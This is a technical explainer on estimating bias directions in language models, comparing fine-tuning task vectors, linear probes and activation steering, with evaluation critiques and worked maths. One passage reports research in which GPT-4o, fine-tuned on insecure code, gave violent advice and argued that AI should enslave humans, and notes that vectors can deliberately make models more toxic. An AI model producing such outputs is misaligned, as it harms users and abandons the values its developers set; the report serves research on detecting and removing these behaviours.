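# Estimating bias vectors in language models: linear probes and activation steering compared with fine-tuning

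## What a bias vector is and why one might avoid training a biased model

A bias vector is a direction inside a language model that corresponds to an unwanted behaviour, such as social stereotyping or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user already believes). Pushing the model along this direction increases the behaviour, and pushing it the opposite way may reduce it. The established way to find the direction is to train a copy of the model to show the behaviour and measure how its internal values change. Other methods skip that training and estimate the direction from what the model computes while it processes text.

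A model that assumes nurses are women is one example of a biased model. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write life stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each worker's job and education but not their gender. A second model then classified the subject of each story as a man or a woman. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds of being classified as a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covers 22 models, reports that almost all of them use "she" too often for occupations stereotyped as female.

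In this example, "gender bias" could mean either of two tendencies, so anyone looking for a gender bias vector has to say which one they mean. Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories with US labour statistics and found more women in the stories than in the workforce for all but the most male-dominated jobs. So OLMo has a general tilt towards women. It also has a stereotyped spread between occupations, with secretaries and nurses at the female end and carpenters at the male end. The later stages of training left this spread in place but strengthened the tilt, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. A vector that made every character a little more likely to be a man would correct the tilt but not the stereotype.

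### Weights, activations and directions

Training sets a language model's weights, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations, afresh for each text. A transformer, the standard design, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and adds it to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and in a mid-sized model it might have 4,096 components.

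*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) cites an example from earlier work on gender bias, a sentence that breaks off at "I asked the nurse a question, and". By this point the residual stream must contain whatever will make "she" or "he" more likely later on. If the stream **h** has a large component along a fixed vector **v** when "she" is coming and almost none when "he" is, then the model's tendency towards one pronoun has a direction. The dot product **h**·**v** measures the tendency, and replacing **h** with **h** + α**v** changes it by an amount that depends on α. A vector added in this way is called a steering vector, and α is the steering strength.

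A model's weights can also define directions. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector, usually with billions of components. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes this vector, and the difference between the new vector and the old one gives a direction in the space of weights.

The two spaces meet inside the layers. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, set out, many of the steps in a transformer have the form

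**h**ᵢ₊₁ = W**h**ᵢ + **b**

where W is a matrix of weights and **b** is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of W. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes W and trains a correction ΔW = BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million entries, whereas a LoRA update of rank 32 (B has 32 columns, A has 32 rows) has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A steering vector is smaller still: adding m**v** to the output of the step does the same as changing **b** by m**v**. That is 4,096 numbers. The saving has a price, though. The effect of a weight change, ΔW**h**ᵢ, depends on the input, while a steering vector of fixed strength adds the same thing to every text it touches.

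Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or roughly 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Random vectors in such a space are therefore nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that this has already weakened one line of evidence, because researchers had treated it as meaningful that concept vectors were perpendicular. A cosine of 0.3 between two estimates of the same bias would be far above chance, but the two would still point in largely different directions.

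### Two words with several meanings

"Bias" has three senses in this literature. The behavioural sense, as in the nurse example, is a systematic unwanted tendency in what a model writes. Some authors limit it to bias against social groups. Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, define bias as "prejudices, stereotypes, and discriminatory attitudes against certain groups of people". In this report, the word also covers sycophancy and other tendencies that single out no group. In engineering, bias is the constant **b** in a layer. Xu and colleagues follow common usage and call it the layer's "bias vector". This is confusing, because adding a steering vector to counter a behavioural bias then amounts to changing a layer's bias vector. Below, **b** is always the bias parameter. In statistics, an estimate is biased when it systematically misses its target, which this report calls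 estimation error. Capitalised, "Bias Vector" refers only to the method of Shirafuji and colleagues, who fine-tune a model on stereotypes and subtract the resulting weight change from the original model.

"Task vector" has two senses. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced it for the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

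τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

They then edit a model by setting its weights to θ + λτ, with λ positive to add the task and negative to remove it. A year later, other researchers began using "task vector" for a kind of activation. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as words followed by their opposites, the model forms an activation at certain layers that summarises the task. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to average the residual stream over many prompts at the arrow tokens that separate each word from its answer, then add that average while the model processes a new word with no examples before it. If this works, the model still gives the opposite. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two senses and studies the activation kind. From here on, "task vector" refers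 only to the difference of weights.

### The assumption that behaviours have directions

A vector like **v** may not exist. The assumption that it does is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which applies to every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which applies to some.

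The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that single directions approximate sentiment, gender, truthfulness and many other features well enough to be useful. No experiment can refute the weak version, because any feature that lacks a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of inputs. An experiment could then refute a claim such as "gender stereotyping has a direction at layer 15 of this model, on these sentences."

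How researchers define a feature can determine whether they find it. Lee and colleagues describe work in which researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a label off the activations, to a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. The activations contained the information, but in a form that the first labels did not match. Similarly, a researcher who labels sentences by whether they mention a woman could find nothing if the model tracks something closer to whether the sentence fits a stereotype.

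A bias vector requires both that the model's activations store a feature linearly and that a linear operation can read it out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate parts of the linear representation hypothesis.

### Reasons to look for an alternative to fine-tuning

The most obvious objection to training a biased copy of the model is that someone has to assemble the biased text. Shirafuji and colleagues used 8,498 sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes, with each blank filled in by the stereotyped word (a mild example is "The mother takes care of the children at home"). They trained for 30 passes over the data so that their models would overfit to it. The sentences reflect stereotypes as annotators living in the United States perceived them, so the resulting vector does too. Training-free methods also need examples of the behaviour,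 which weakens the objection about assembling text. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, for instance, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) prompt the model itself to write them.

Another reason to avoid training a biased model is that the model itself may be harmful. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments. The copy produced toxic text 57% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the original, and was almost exactly as fluent. Subtracting the task vector from the original reduced its rate to 0.8%. An organisation may reasonably not want a model like the toxic copy on its servers, and even if the copy is deleted, adding the task vector to the original with λ = 1 recreates it exactly. Training-free methods avoid the separate training run that optimises a model for the harm, but their vectors can also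 be used to make a model worse on purpose, as Perin and colleagues show by adding theirs with a positive sign.

The reason Perin and colleagues emphasize most is the amount of training required. Each new trait needs its own fine-tuned checkpoint before a bias vector can be computed by subtraction, and each new model needs a whole new set of checkpoints. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, for a total of 104 runs. They used only one random seed for each combination because more would have required substantially more compute.

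The most troubling reason to avoid training a biased model is that fine-tuning may teach it more than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, compared with 0% for the original. For example, it offered violent advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. The researchers suspect that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content.

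Discrimination is among the side effects. Domingues and colleagues measured its increase as a share of the largest increase possible for each model, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Fine-tuning on insecure code alone raised discrimination by 0.18 on average. Across all thirteen datasets, the increase was 0.70 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.33 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.01 for Gemma-4-31B and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma and Qwen are the most recent of the eight models, so the problem may be fading. Their low scores may also be an artefact, at least for Qwen, because the LoRA updates left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. Part of Ministral's increase may come from general damage to the model, which scored nearly seven percentage points lower on tests of ability.

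Fine-tuning can make a model biased even without bad training examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on samples that were each well behaved in their own setting raised failure rates on gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The models had applied behavior that was acceptable in one context to another where it was not.

A task vector includes everything that training changed, including any side effects, and subtraction doesn't separate the stereotype from the rest. An activation direction can also include unrelated differences if the examples used to compute it differ in more than the bias. The case for training-free methods therefore depends on how good their estimates are, not on the faults of fine-tuning.

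### Four questions to ask of any estimate

Running the same method again with a fresh sample of examples or a different random seed should give nearly the same bias vector. Cosine similarity between the runs measures this repeatability, with the chance level of 1/√*d* as the baseline.

A bias vector may not be unique. One method can return the same vector every time while another returns a nearly perpendicular vector that reduces the stereotype just as well. Neither would then be the only direction of the bias, and removing one might leave the other functional. Uniqueness also depends partly on which vectors count as different. Doubling a vector's length does not change its direction, but other cases are harder, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations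 they treat as the same.

Lee and colleagues stress that a probe can read a feature from the activations even if the model doesn't use it to produce its output. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the feature, and the intervention needs controls. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a random vector of matching size, toxic output stayed at 4.8%, so the drop to 0.8% with their toxicity vector came from its particular direction and not just from changing the weights. They also trained the model directly away from toxic text, which brought toxic output to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to over ten billion. A model that writes gibberish doesn't express stereotypes either, so a fall in bias means little unless the model still works.

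A bias vector estimated from sentences about nurses ought to carry over to new inputs, such as sentences about secretaries, longer texts, and prompts not written to test for bias. In the OLMo study, when the prompt stated the worker's gender, later training changed the stories about women and men differently, most clearly in how varied their content was. These differences largely disappeared when the model had to supply the gender itself. A vector fitted to one of these situations could therefore pass every test there and have little effect in the other.

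## Weight-space bias vectors made by fine-tuning

Ilharco and colleagues use the term "task arithmetic" for adding, subtracting and scaling a task vector τ. They choose the scale λ by trying several values on held-out data.

Subtraction is a bolder step than addition. Adding the vector with λ = 1 gives back a model that someone actually trained, whereas subtracting it gives a model on the far side of the original, at a point no training run has visited. A Taylor expansion shows why this can still work. Let f(θ) be any measure of a model with weights θ, such as how often it writes toxic text or how badly it predicts ordinary text. For small λ,

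f(θ − λτ) ≈ f(θ) − λ τ·∇f(θ) + ½λ² τᵀHτ

where ∇f is the gradient of f and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The term in λ changes sign with the direction of travel, so if moving towards the toxic copy raises toxicity, moving away lowers it. The term in λ² has the same sign both ways. For the error on ordinary text, pretraining has already brought the gradient close to zero, which leaves mostly the λ² term. The benefit therefore grows roughly in proportion to λ, and the damage in proportion to its square.

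In the 2022 toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues generated a thousand texts from each version of GPT-2 Large and scored them with an automatic classifier. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model lost little fluency, with perplexity on Wikipedia articles rising only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the model on non-toxic comments from the same source did slightly worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. The difference in toxicity between the two methods is only ten texts in a thousand.

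Their image experiments distinguish the intended effect from the side effects more clearly. Subtracting task vectors from a large image classifier cut its average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and its accuracy on a control task from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size also cut control accuracy to 72.9%, but left average target accuracy at 60.9%. The method has since become routine. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists negation among the basic operations on task vectors, with toxicity as its example.

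### The Bias Vector method

Shirafuji and colleagues applied this method to social stereotypes in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three small models that fill in missing words rather than write continuous text. StereoSet has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless word for each blank, and they trained the models only on the stereotyped version. They report 8,498 sentences, of which 3,989 concern race, 3,269 profession, 996 gender and 604 religion, but these four counts add up to 8,858, so one of the figures must be wrong.

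They then hid 15% of the tokens at random and trained each model to predict them. With θ for the original weights and V for the Bias Vector, the debiased model is

θ_debiased = θ − λV

They exclude the layer-normalisation weights from the subtraction, arguing that these layers only rescale activations and do not learn bias. Training the biased models took several hours on four GPUs.

Shirafuji and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and averaged the resulting bias scores. They did not compare the ten vectors with one another, so the experiment shows how much the bias score varies between runs, but not whether the runs produce the same direction.

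### How SEAT measures bias

The bias scores come from the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, which looks at the vectors a model assigns to whole sentences. Each test has two sets of target sentences, X and Y, and two sets of attribute sentences, A and B. In a test called SEAT-8, X is about science ("The experiment is here") and Y about the arts ("This is a symphony"), while A and B mention men and women ("That is a father", "That is a mother"). For each target sentence w, the test computes how much closer it lies to A than to B:

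s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is then

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of s over all the target sentences. (The formula printed in the paper takes it over the attribute sentences, which looks like a slip, since the researchers ran existing evaluation code.) A positive d on SEAT-8 means that science sentences lie closer to the male sentences than arts sentences do. Unmodified BERT scores 0.783.

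The overall score is the average absolute value of d across tests of gender, race and religion, so zero is ideal. Taking absolute values hides the direction of the association, so a model that links science with women can score as badly as one that links it with men. Because SEAT measures how a model represents sentences rather than what it predicts or writes, a lower score is only indirect evidence about bias in its behaviour.

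Shirafuji and colleagues used GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, to check that the debiased models still worked. The table gives both scores for vectors made from all four stereotype categories.

| Model | Score | Original | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SEAT | 0.672 | 0.447 | 0.446 | 0.202 |
| BERT | GLUE | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.367 |
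| ALBERT | SEAT | 0.675 | 0.534 | 0.311 | 0.201 |
| ALBERT | GLUE | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.473 | 0.373 |
| RoBERTa | SEAT | 0.733 | 0.570 | 0.272 | 0.411 |
| RoBERTa | GLUE | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.737 | 0.370 |

At λ = 1, the method lowers all three bias scores, by 0.177 on average, and barely changes the GLUE scores. But GLUE is a lenient test here, because the researchers fine-tuned every debiased model on each GLUE task before testing it, and a slightly damaged model could recover during that training. Its bias could also return, and they do not report SEAT scores for the retrained models.

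### A bias score near zero can mean a broken model

BERT gets its best SEAT bias score, 0.202, at λ = 100, but its GLUE average at that setting is 0.367, down from 0.776. (The averages for the original and λ = 1 models are about 0.02 higher than the individual task scores imply, which is negligible compared with this drop.) On several tasks all three models get exactly the same score, for example 0.509 on the sentiment of film reviews, as would happen if each model gave one fixed answer to every question even after fine-tuning on the task.

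Such a model looks unbiased because of how d is calculated. Once the sentence vectors carry little meaning, a sentence's topic, science or the arts, has little effect on where its vector lies relative to those of the male and female sentences. The two means in the numerator move closer together while σ still reflects the remaining scatter, so d shrinks towards zero. Shirafuji and colleagues also conclude that the small effect sizes at large λ come from collapse, not debiasing.

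They had expected that, if V captures a stereotype, increasing λ would first remove the association and then reverse it, so that a model that linked science with men would begin to link it with women. Instead, the scores converged on zero as they varied λ from 0.01 to 10,000. But on the two individual tests they examined, SEAT-8 for gender and SEAT-5b for race, the association did reverse before the scores collapsed. This is better evidence for the method than the average scores, since general damage to the model gives no obvious reason for a reversal. A random vector of the same size, as used in the toxicity experiment, would have tested directly whether general damage could cause the reversal, but they did not try one.

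The damage starts well below λ = 100. At λ = 10, all three models score zero on the grammar test. BERT's bias score is the same as at λ = 1, and its GLUE average is a tenth of a point lower. RoBERTa has a much lower bias score at this setting and keeps most of its other abilities, so the usable range of λ differs between models. Finding that range requires testing a model's abilities as well as its bias, preferably with an ability test that needs no further training.

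### Vectors for one category of stereotype

Shirafuji and colleagues also made separate vectors for race, profession, gender and religion. At λ = 1, the gender vector worsened ALBERT's overall SEAT score from 0.675 to 0.736. The profession vector improved RoBERTa's from 0.733 to 0.657, even though SEAT has no proper test of profession bias.

They attribute the profession result to overlap, because a sentence such as "Engineers are male" contains a stereotype about both a job and gender. Subtracting both vectors may therefore remove the shared part twice. Ilharco and colleagues had seen a similar overlap among image tasks. Most of their task vectors were nearly perpendicular, but those for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, were less so.

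The ALBERT result may not be leakage. On the six SEAT tests of gender, the gender vector changed ALBERT's average only from 0.623 to 0.616, so the worsening would have to be in the race and religion tests. It would be odd for a vector trained on gender stereotypes to barely change the gender scores but worsen the religion scores. The religion vector, trained on different sentences, also gave ALBERT almost the same overall score, 0.735, and the two vectors' scores are within 0.001 of each other on BERT and RoBERTa as well. The simplest explanation is that neither vector had much effect and the original models' scores were calculated slightly differently. If so, that difference would also account for much of the profession vector's apparent effect on RoBERTa, since the gender and religion vectors gave that model 0.672 and 0.671.

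The training settings fit this explanation. Shirafuji and colleagues set the learning rate to rise to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, but thirty passes over the combined vector's 8,498 sentences, in batches of 128, take only about 2,000 steps. Training ended with the learning rate at a fifth of its full value. With the same settings, the 996 gender sentences would give about 240 steps, ending at 2.4% of the full value. Summed over all steps, the learning rate for the gender vector is about a seventieth of that for the combined vector. The optimiser moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the gender vector may be very short.

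If so, λ = 1 is a much weaker intervention for the gender vector than for the combined one. At λ = 100, the gender vector did cut BERT's average on the gender tests from 0.621 to 0.310, but without GLUE scores for that setting, we can't tell whether it reduced bias or damaged the model. A value of λ means little without the vector's length, which varies in other experiments too. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that task vectors from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differ in size by a factor of about 30.

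Even the combined vector only lowered BERT's average on the gender tests from 0.621 to 0.617 at λ = 1, so nearly all of BERT's overall improvement must have come from the race and religion tests. Iterative Nullspace Projection, which fits a gender classifier to the sentence vectors and projects out the directions it uses, reached 0.204 on the same gender tests.

### Later tests on predictions and on larger models

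The result for gender is more favourable on a different benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence. The ideal score is 50%. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes Bias Vector among its baselines and reports that it brought BERT from 58.01% to 51.74% on gender and from 58.12% to 52.90% on race. The paper's SEAT figures for Bias Vector match averages in the original paper on the method, so only the CrowS-Pairs results are new. CrowS-Pairs is closer to measuring behaviour than SEAT is, because its scores depend on the model's predictions.

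Lan and colleagues also provide clearer evidence of leakage between categories, though their method does not use task vectors. They fine-tuned the model to make the same predictions whichever social group a prompt mentions. They did this only for gender and race, yet BERT's score for religion went from 71.39% to 43.81%, while its score for age moved further from 50%, from 55.23% to 63.22%. Editing one bias can evidently shift others for better or worse, and tests of only the targeted category would miss these shifts.

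In *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied task vectors to three sizes of OPT and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which are models that generate text. They trained LoRA updates on biased text and tried values of λ from 0 to 1. For LLaMA-2 at λ = 0.6, the share of CrowS-Pairs sentences on which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 66.7% to 58.8%. Perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89, and accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 59.2% to 57.1%. At λ = 1 the bias score was lower still, but common-sense accuracy fell to 52.4%, and the model answered one prompt about Sikhs incoherently and on another subject.

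CrowS-Pairs has the same weakness as SEAT at the extremes, since a model that chose between the sentences at random would score a perfect 50%. Random choice is unlikely to explain the result at λ = 0.6, because perplexity rose only slightly. Dige and colleagues also compared task vectors with a method that directly edits the weights it identifies as most involved in bias. On LLaMA-2, direct editing left more bias (61.3%) than the task vector and lowered accuracy on a trivia test from 62.0% to 49.0%, while the task vector lowered it only to 61.8%. On two of the OPT models, however, direct editing removed more bias than the task vector did.

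### Scaling and fairness between groups

A single λ can also affect groups of people differently. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues studied this with hate-speech detectors in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025). They split labelled posts by the group each post concerned, fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-2 on each part, and added all the task vectors to the original model with the same λ. These vectors encode a useful skill rather than a bias, but the experiment shows how scaling affects fairness.

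The study measures unfairness in two ways. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the detector flags a post. Equalised odds difference is the gap between groups in the detector's true positive and false positive rates. A detector that flags nothing scores zero, the best possible score, on both, so these measures also need an accuracy score alongside them.

For the gender groups, accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.2, where the gaps were relatively large. Above 0.3, the gaps narrowed while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Individual groups varied considerably around the average. With λ set for the best training accuracy, fairness was better than under full fine-tuning for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups.

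Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues then added the vector for a single group to a model fine-tuned on everyone. The vector for men narrowed both gaps on average, although accuracy for women was consistently lower. The vector for Native Americans, the group with the second-fewest posts about race, left accuracy stable but widened the gaps.

They also derive an upper bound on the demographic parity difference:

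DPD ≤ 2L Σ_g |λ_g − 1| ‖Δθ_g‖

Here Δθ_g is the task vector for group g, λ_g is its scale, and L limits how fast the detector's output can change as its weights change. The bound allows larger changes in fairness when the vectors are longer, so it is useful to check their length before scaling them. The bound explains the experiment less well, because it assumes that the model with every λ_g equal to 1 treats all groups equally and requires the scales to add up to the number of groups. If all the scales are equal, each must be 1, so the bound does not strictly cover the experiment that varied one shared λ.

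### What else the difference contains

Fine-tuning on biased text teaches a model other features of that text besides the bias. Dige and colleagues trained on 4,229 StereoSet stereotypes and 10,643 online comments labelled as identity attacks or sexually explicit. Their vector may therefore contain hostility, sexual content and the style of internet comments as well as stereotypes. They found lower bias even in categories that the training data did not target, such as nationality and socioeconomic status, but it is hard to say why when the vector may combine so many things.

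A vector trained on bad text may also contain abilities worth keeping. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one LoRA update for LLaMA-7B on good answers to instructions and another on false answers written by ChatGPT. Writing a fluent false answer requires grammar and an understanding of the question, so subtracting the second update, scaled by λ, from the first removes some of both. Above λ = 0.6, the text became noticeably repetitive. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the model at λ = 0.6 chose the tortoise and then repeated variations of the same sentence.

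Their method treats whatever the two updates share as general ability. For each row of the weight matrix, let **v**⁺ be the good update and **v**⁻ the bad one, and let **v̂**⁺ and **v̂**⁻ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. The method takes **v̂**⁺ + **v̂**⁻ as the shared direction, removes the part of **v**⁻ along it, and subtracts only the remainder. When the training answers were toxic instead of false, this reduced toxic responses from 12.5% to 6.0% at its best setting, compared with 10.0% for plain subtraction.

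It is less clear that the method isolates the bad behaviour. A little algebra shows that the remainder always equals

½|**v**⁻| (**v̂**⁻ − **v̂**⁺)

Subtracting the bias vector removes half of the bad update and lengthens the good one by the same amount, so some of the improvement may come from strengthening the good training. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) instead separate the task vector along principal components and negate only those they associate with undesired knowledge. They report better removal of bias, toxicity and memorised text than earlier task arithmetic, with less loss of general ability.

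A more direct way to remove topic, style and format from a stereotype vector would be to train a second copy of BERT on anti-stereotyped sentences and subtract its weights from those of the stereotyped copy. Whatever both copies had learned about short sentences on race, jobs and religion would largely cancel. Ilharco and colleagues show that differences between task vectors can isolate what distinguishes two datasets. They built a vector for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by taking the one for Amazon reviews and adding the difference between two vectors trained only to predict each site's text. StereoSet supplies an anti-stereotyped word for every blank, but Shirafuji and colleagues left out the sentences with those words.

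## Linear probes and the directions they give

A researcher can look for a training-free estimate of the bias vector by recording the model's activations on text that shows a behaviour and text that does not, then searching for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. A linear probe tests whether such a direction exists, and its weight vector, called the probe direction, is one candidate for the bias vector.

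### Fitting a probe, step by step

*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) applied the method to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 1,280 components. Dubey first generated a contrast set of 70 biased statements, such as "Women are too emotional to be CEOs", and 70 neutral ones, such as "The engineer solved the problem efficiently". The statements cover gender, race, age, religion, disability and socioeconomic status, so a single probe has to detect several kinds of prejudice.

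The researcher then runs each statement through the model and records the activations at every layer. The model produces a vector for each token, but the probe takes one vector per statement. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, average over all tokens of a text. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, average over the tokens of the model's reply. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses a single token, the answer to a multiple-choice question.

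Next comes a separate logistic regression for each layer. It turns an activation **h** into a probability that the statement is biased:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + c))

Fitting chooses the weight vector **w** and the constant c so that the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible.

A good fit to the training examples means very little. Dubey's reported accuracies match a test set of 42 statements, which would leave 98 for training. In 1,280 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 98 points perfectly, however they are labelled. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image classifier with 100 training images per concept, and the probes separated the training data perfectly for all 148 concepts. When the data can be separated perfectly, there is no best **w**, because making **w** longer always improves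 the fit slightly, and the direction depends on the optimisation algorithm. Adding a penalty on the length of **w** gives a single answer, which depends on the size of the penalty.

The probe therefore has to classify statements that it was not fitted to. Dubey reports these results for the residual stream (the counts assume the test set of 42):

| Layer | Accuracy | Correct out of 42 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
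| 5 | 83.3% | 35 | 0.959 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 36 | 0.971 |
| 15 | 97.6% | 41 | 0.998 |
| 16 | 100% | 42 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 97.6% | 41 | 1.000 |
| 35 | 100% | 42 | 1.000 |

AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen biased statement a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Dubey then chose layer 16. The probe at layer 15 classified five more statements correctly than the one at layer 10, which is probably a real improvement, but layer 16 beat layers 15 and 25 by only one statement. Even a perfect score on 42 statements is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Choosing the best of 36 layers on the test statements also inflates the winning score. Keeping a third set of statements for the final test would avoid this. The best layer for detection may also not be the best one for changing behaviour. In the Llama model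 that Herbster and colleagues studied, honest and dishonest replies were furthest apart around layer 32, but steering worked best around layer 26.

The last step is to read off the weight vector and divide it by its length. If the researcher rescaled each component of the activations to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting, they must first divide each weight by that component's original standard deviation. Herbster and colleagues then multiply the unit vector by the gap between the two class means along it, so a steering strength of 1 shifts the activations by that gap. Dubey used the probes only to choose the layer and used a difference of means as the steering vector.

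### Four formulas for a direction

Logistic regression is one of several ways to get a direction from the same recordings. Let **μ**₊ be the average activation on biased text, **μ**₋ the average on neutral text, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Four common choices are:

- **Logistic regression:** the **w** that minimises the average of log(1 + e^−y(**w**·**h** + c)) plus (α/2)‖**w**‖², where y is +1 for biased text and −1 for neutral text, and α sets the penalty
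- **Difference of means:** **μ**₊ − **μ**₋
- **Linear discriminant:** Σ⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)
- **First principal component of paired differences:** the unit vector **v** that maximises the sum of (**v**·**d**ᵢ)² over all pairs, where **d**ᵢ is the activation on the biased member of pair i minus the activation on the neutral member

The linear discriminant maximises the squared gap between the class means relative to the variance within the classes. It would point the same way as the difference of means if activations varied equally in all directions, but real activations do not. It is hard to estimate because it requires inverting the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate of Σ has no inverse unless the researcher adds a correction.

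Chand and colleagues follow earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word vectors. They pair short texts such as "He is" and "She is", subtract one activation from the other, and take the principal component, which is the dominant direction among the differences. Standard software subtracts the average difference before computing principal components. Here that average is the difference of means, so subtracting it would discard what all the pairs have in common and keep only how they differ.

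The direction also depends on the contrast set. Their "He is" and "She is" pairs give a direction from female to male, which represents gender but not stereotyping. Dubey's statements give a direction from neutral to prejudiced text. A model could distinguish men from women, and prejudiced from neutral sentences, without itself assuming that nurses are women.

### A worked example

Take activations with only two components. The first carries the bias and also varies with how emotional the wording is. The second varies with the emotional wording alone. Biased and neutral text differ in their means by (1, 0). Within each class, both components have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so Σ has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), both divided by 0.36. The discriminant is therefore

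Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

Its cosine similarity with the true difference is 1/√(1 + 0.64) = 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees. It puts almost as much weight on the second component as on the first, although the second has the same average for biased and neutral text.

The extra weight improves detection because subtracting most of the second component removes emotional wording from the first. Along (1, 0), the class means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart, but the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. Logistic regression with plenty of data and no penalty gives the same direction as the discriminant.

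| Direction | Vector | Cosine with the true difference | Accuracy as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 80% |
| First principal component, random pairs | (1, 0.74) | 0.81 | 62% |

When pairs are matched at random, the principal component errs in the opposite direction, because it tilts towards whatever varies most. If both members of each pair had equally emotional wording, their shared variation in emotional wording would cancel and the component would move towards (1, 0).

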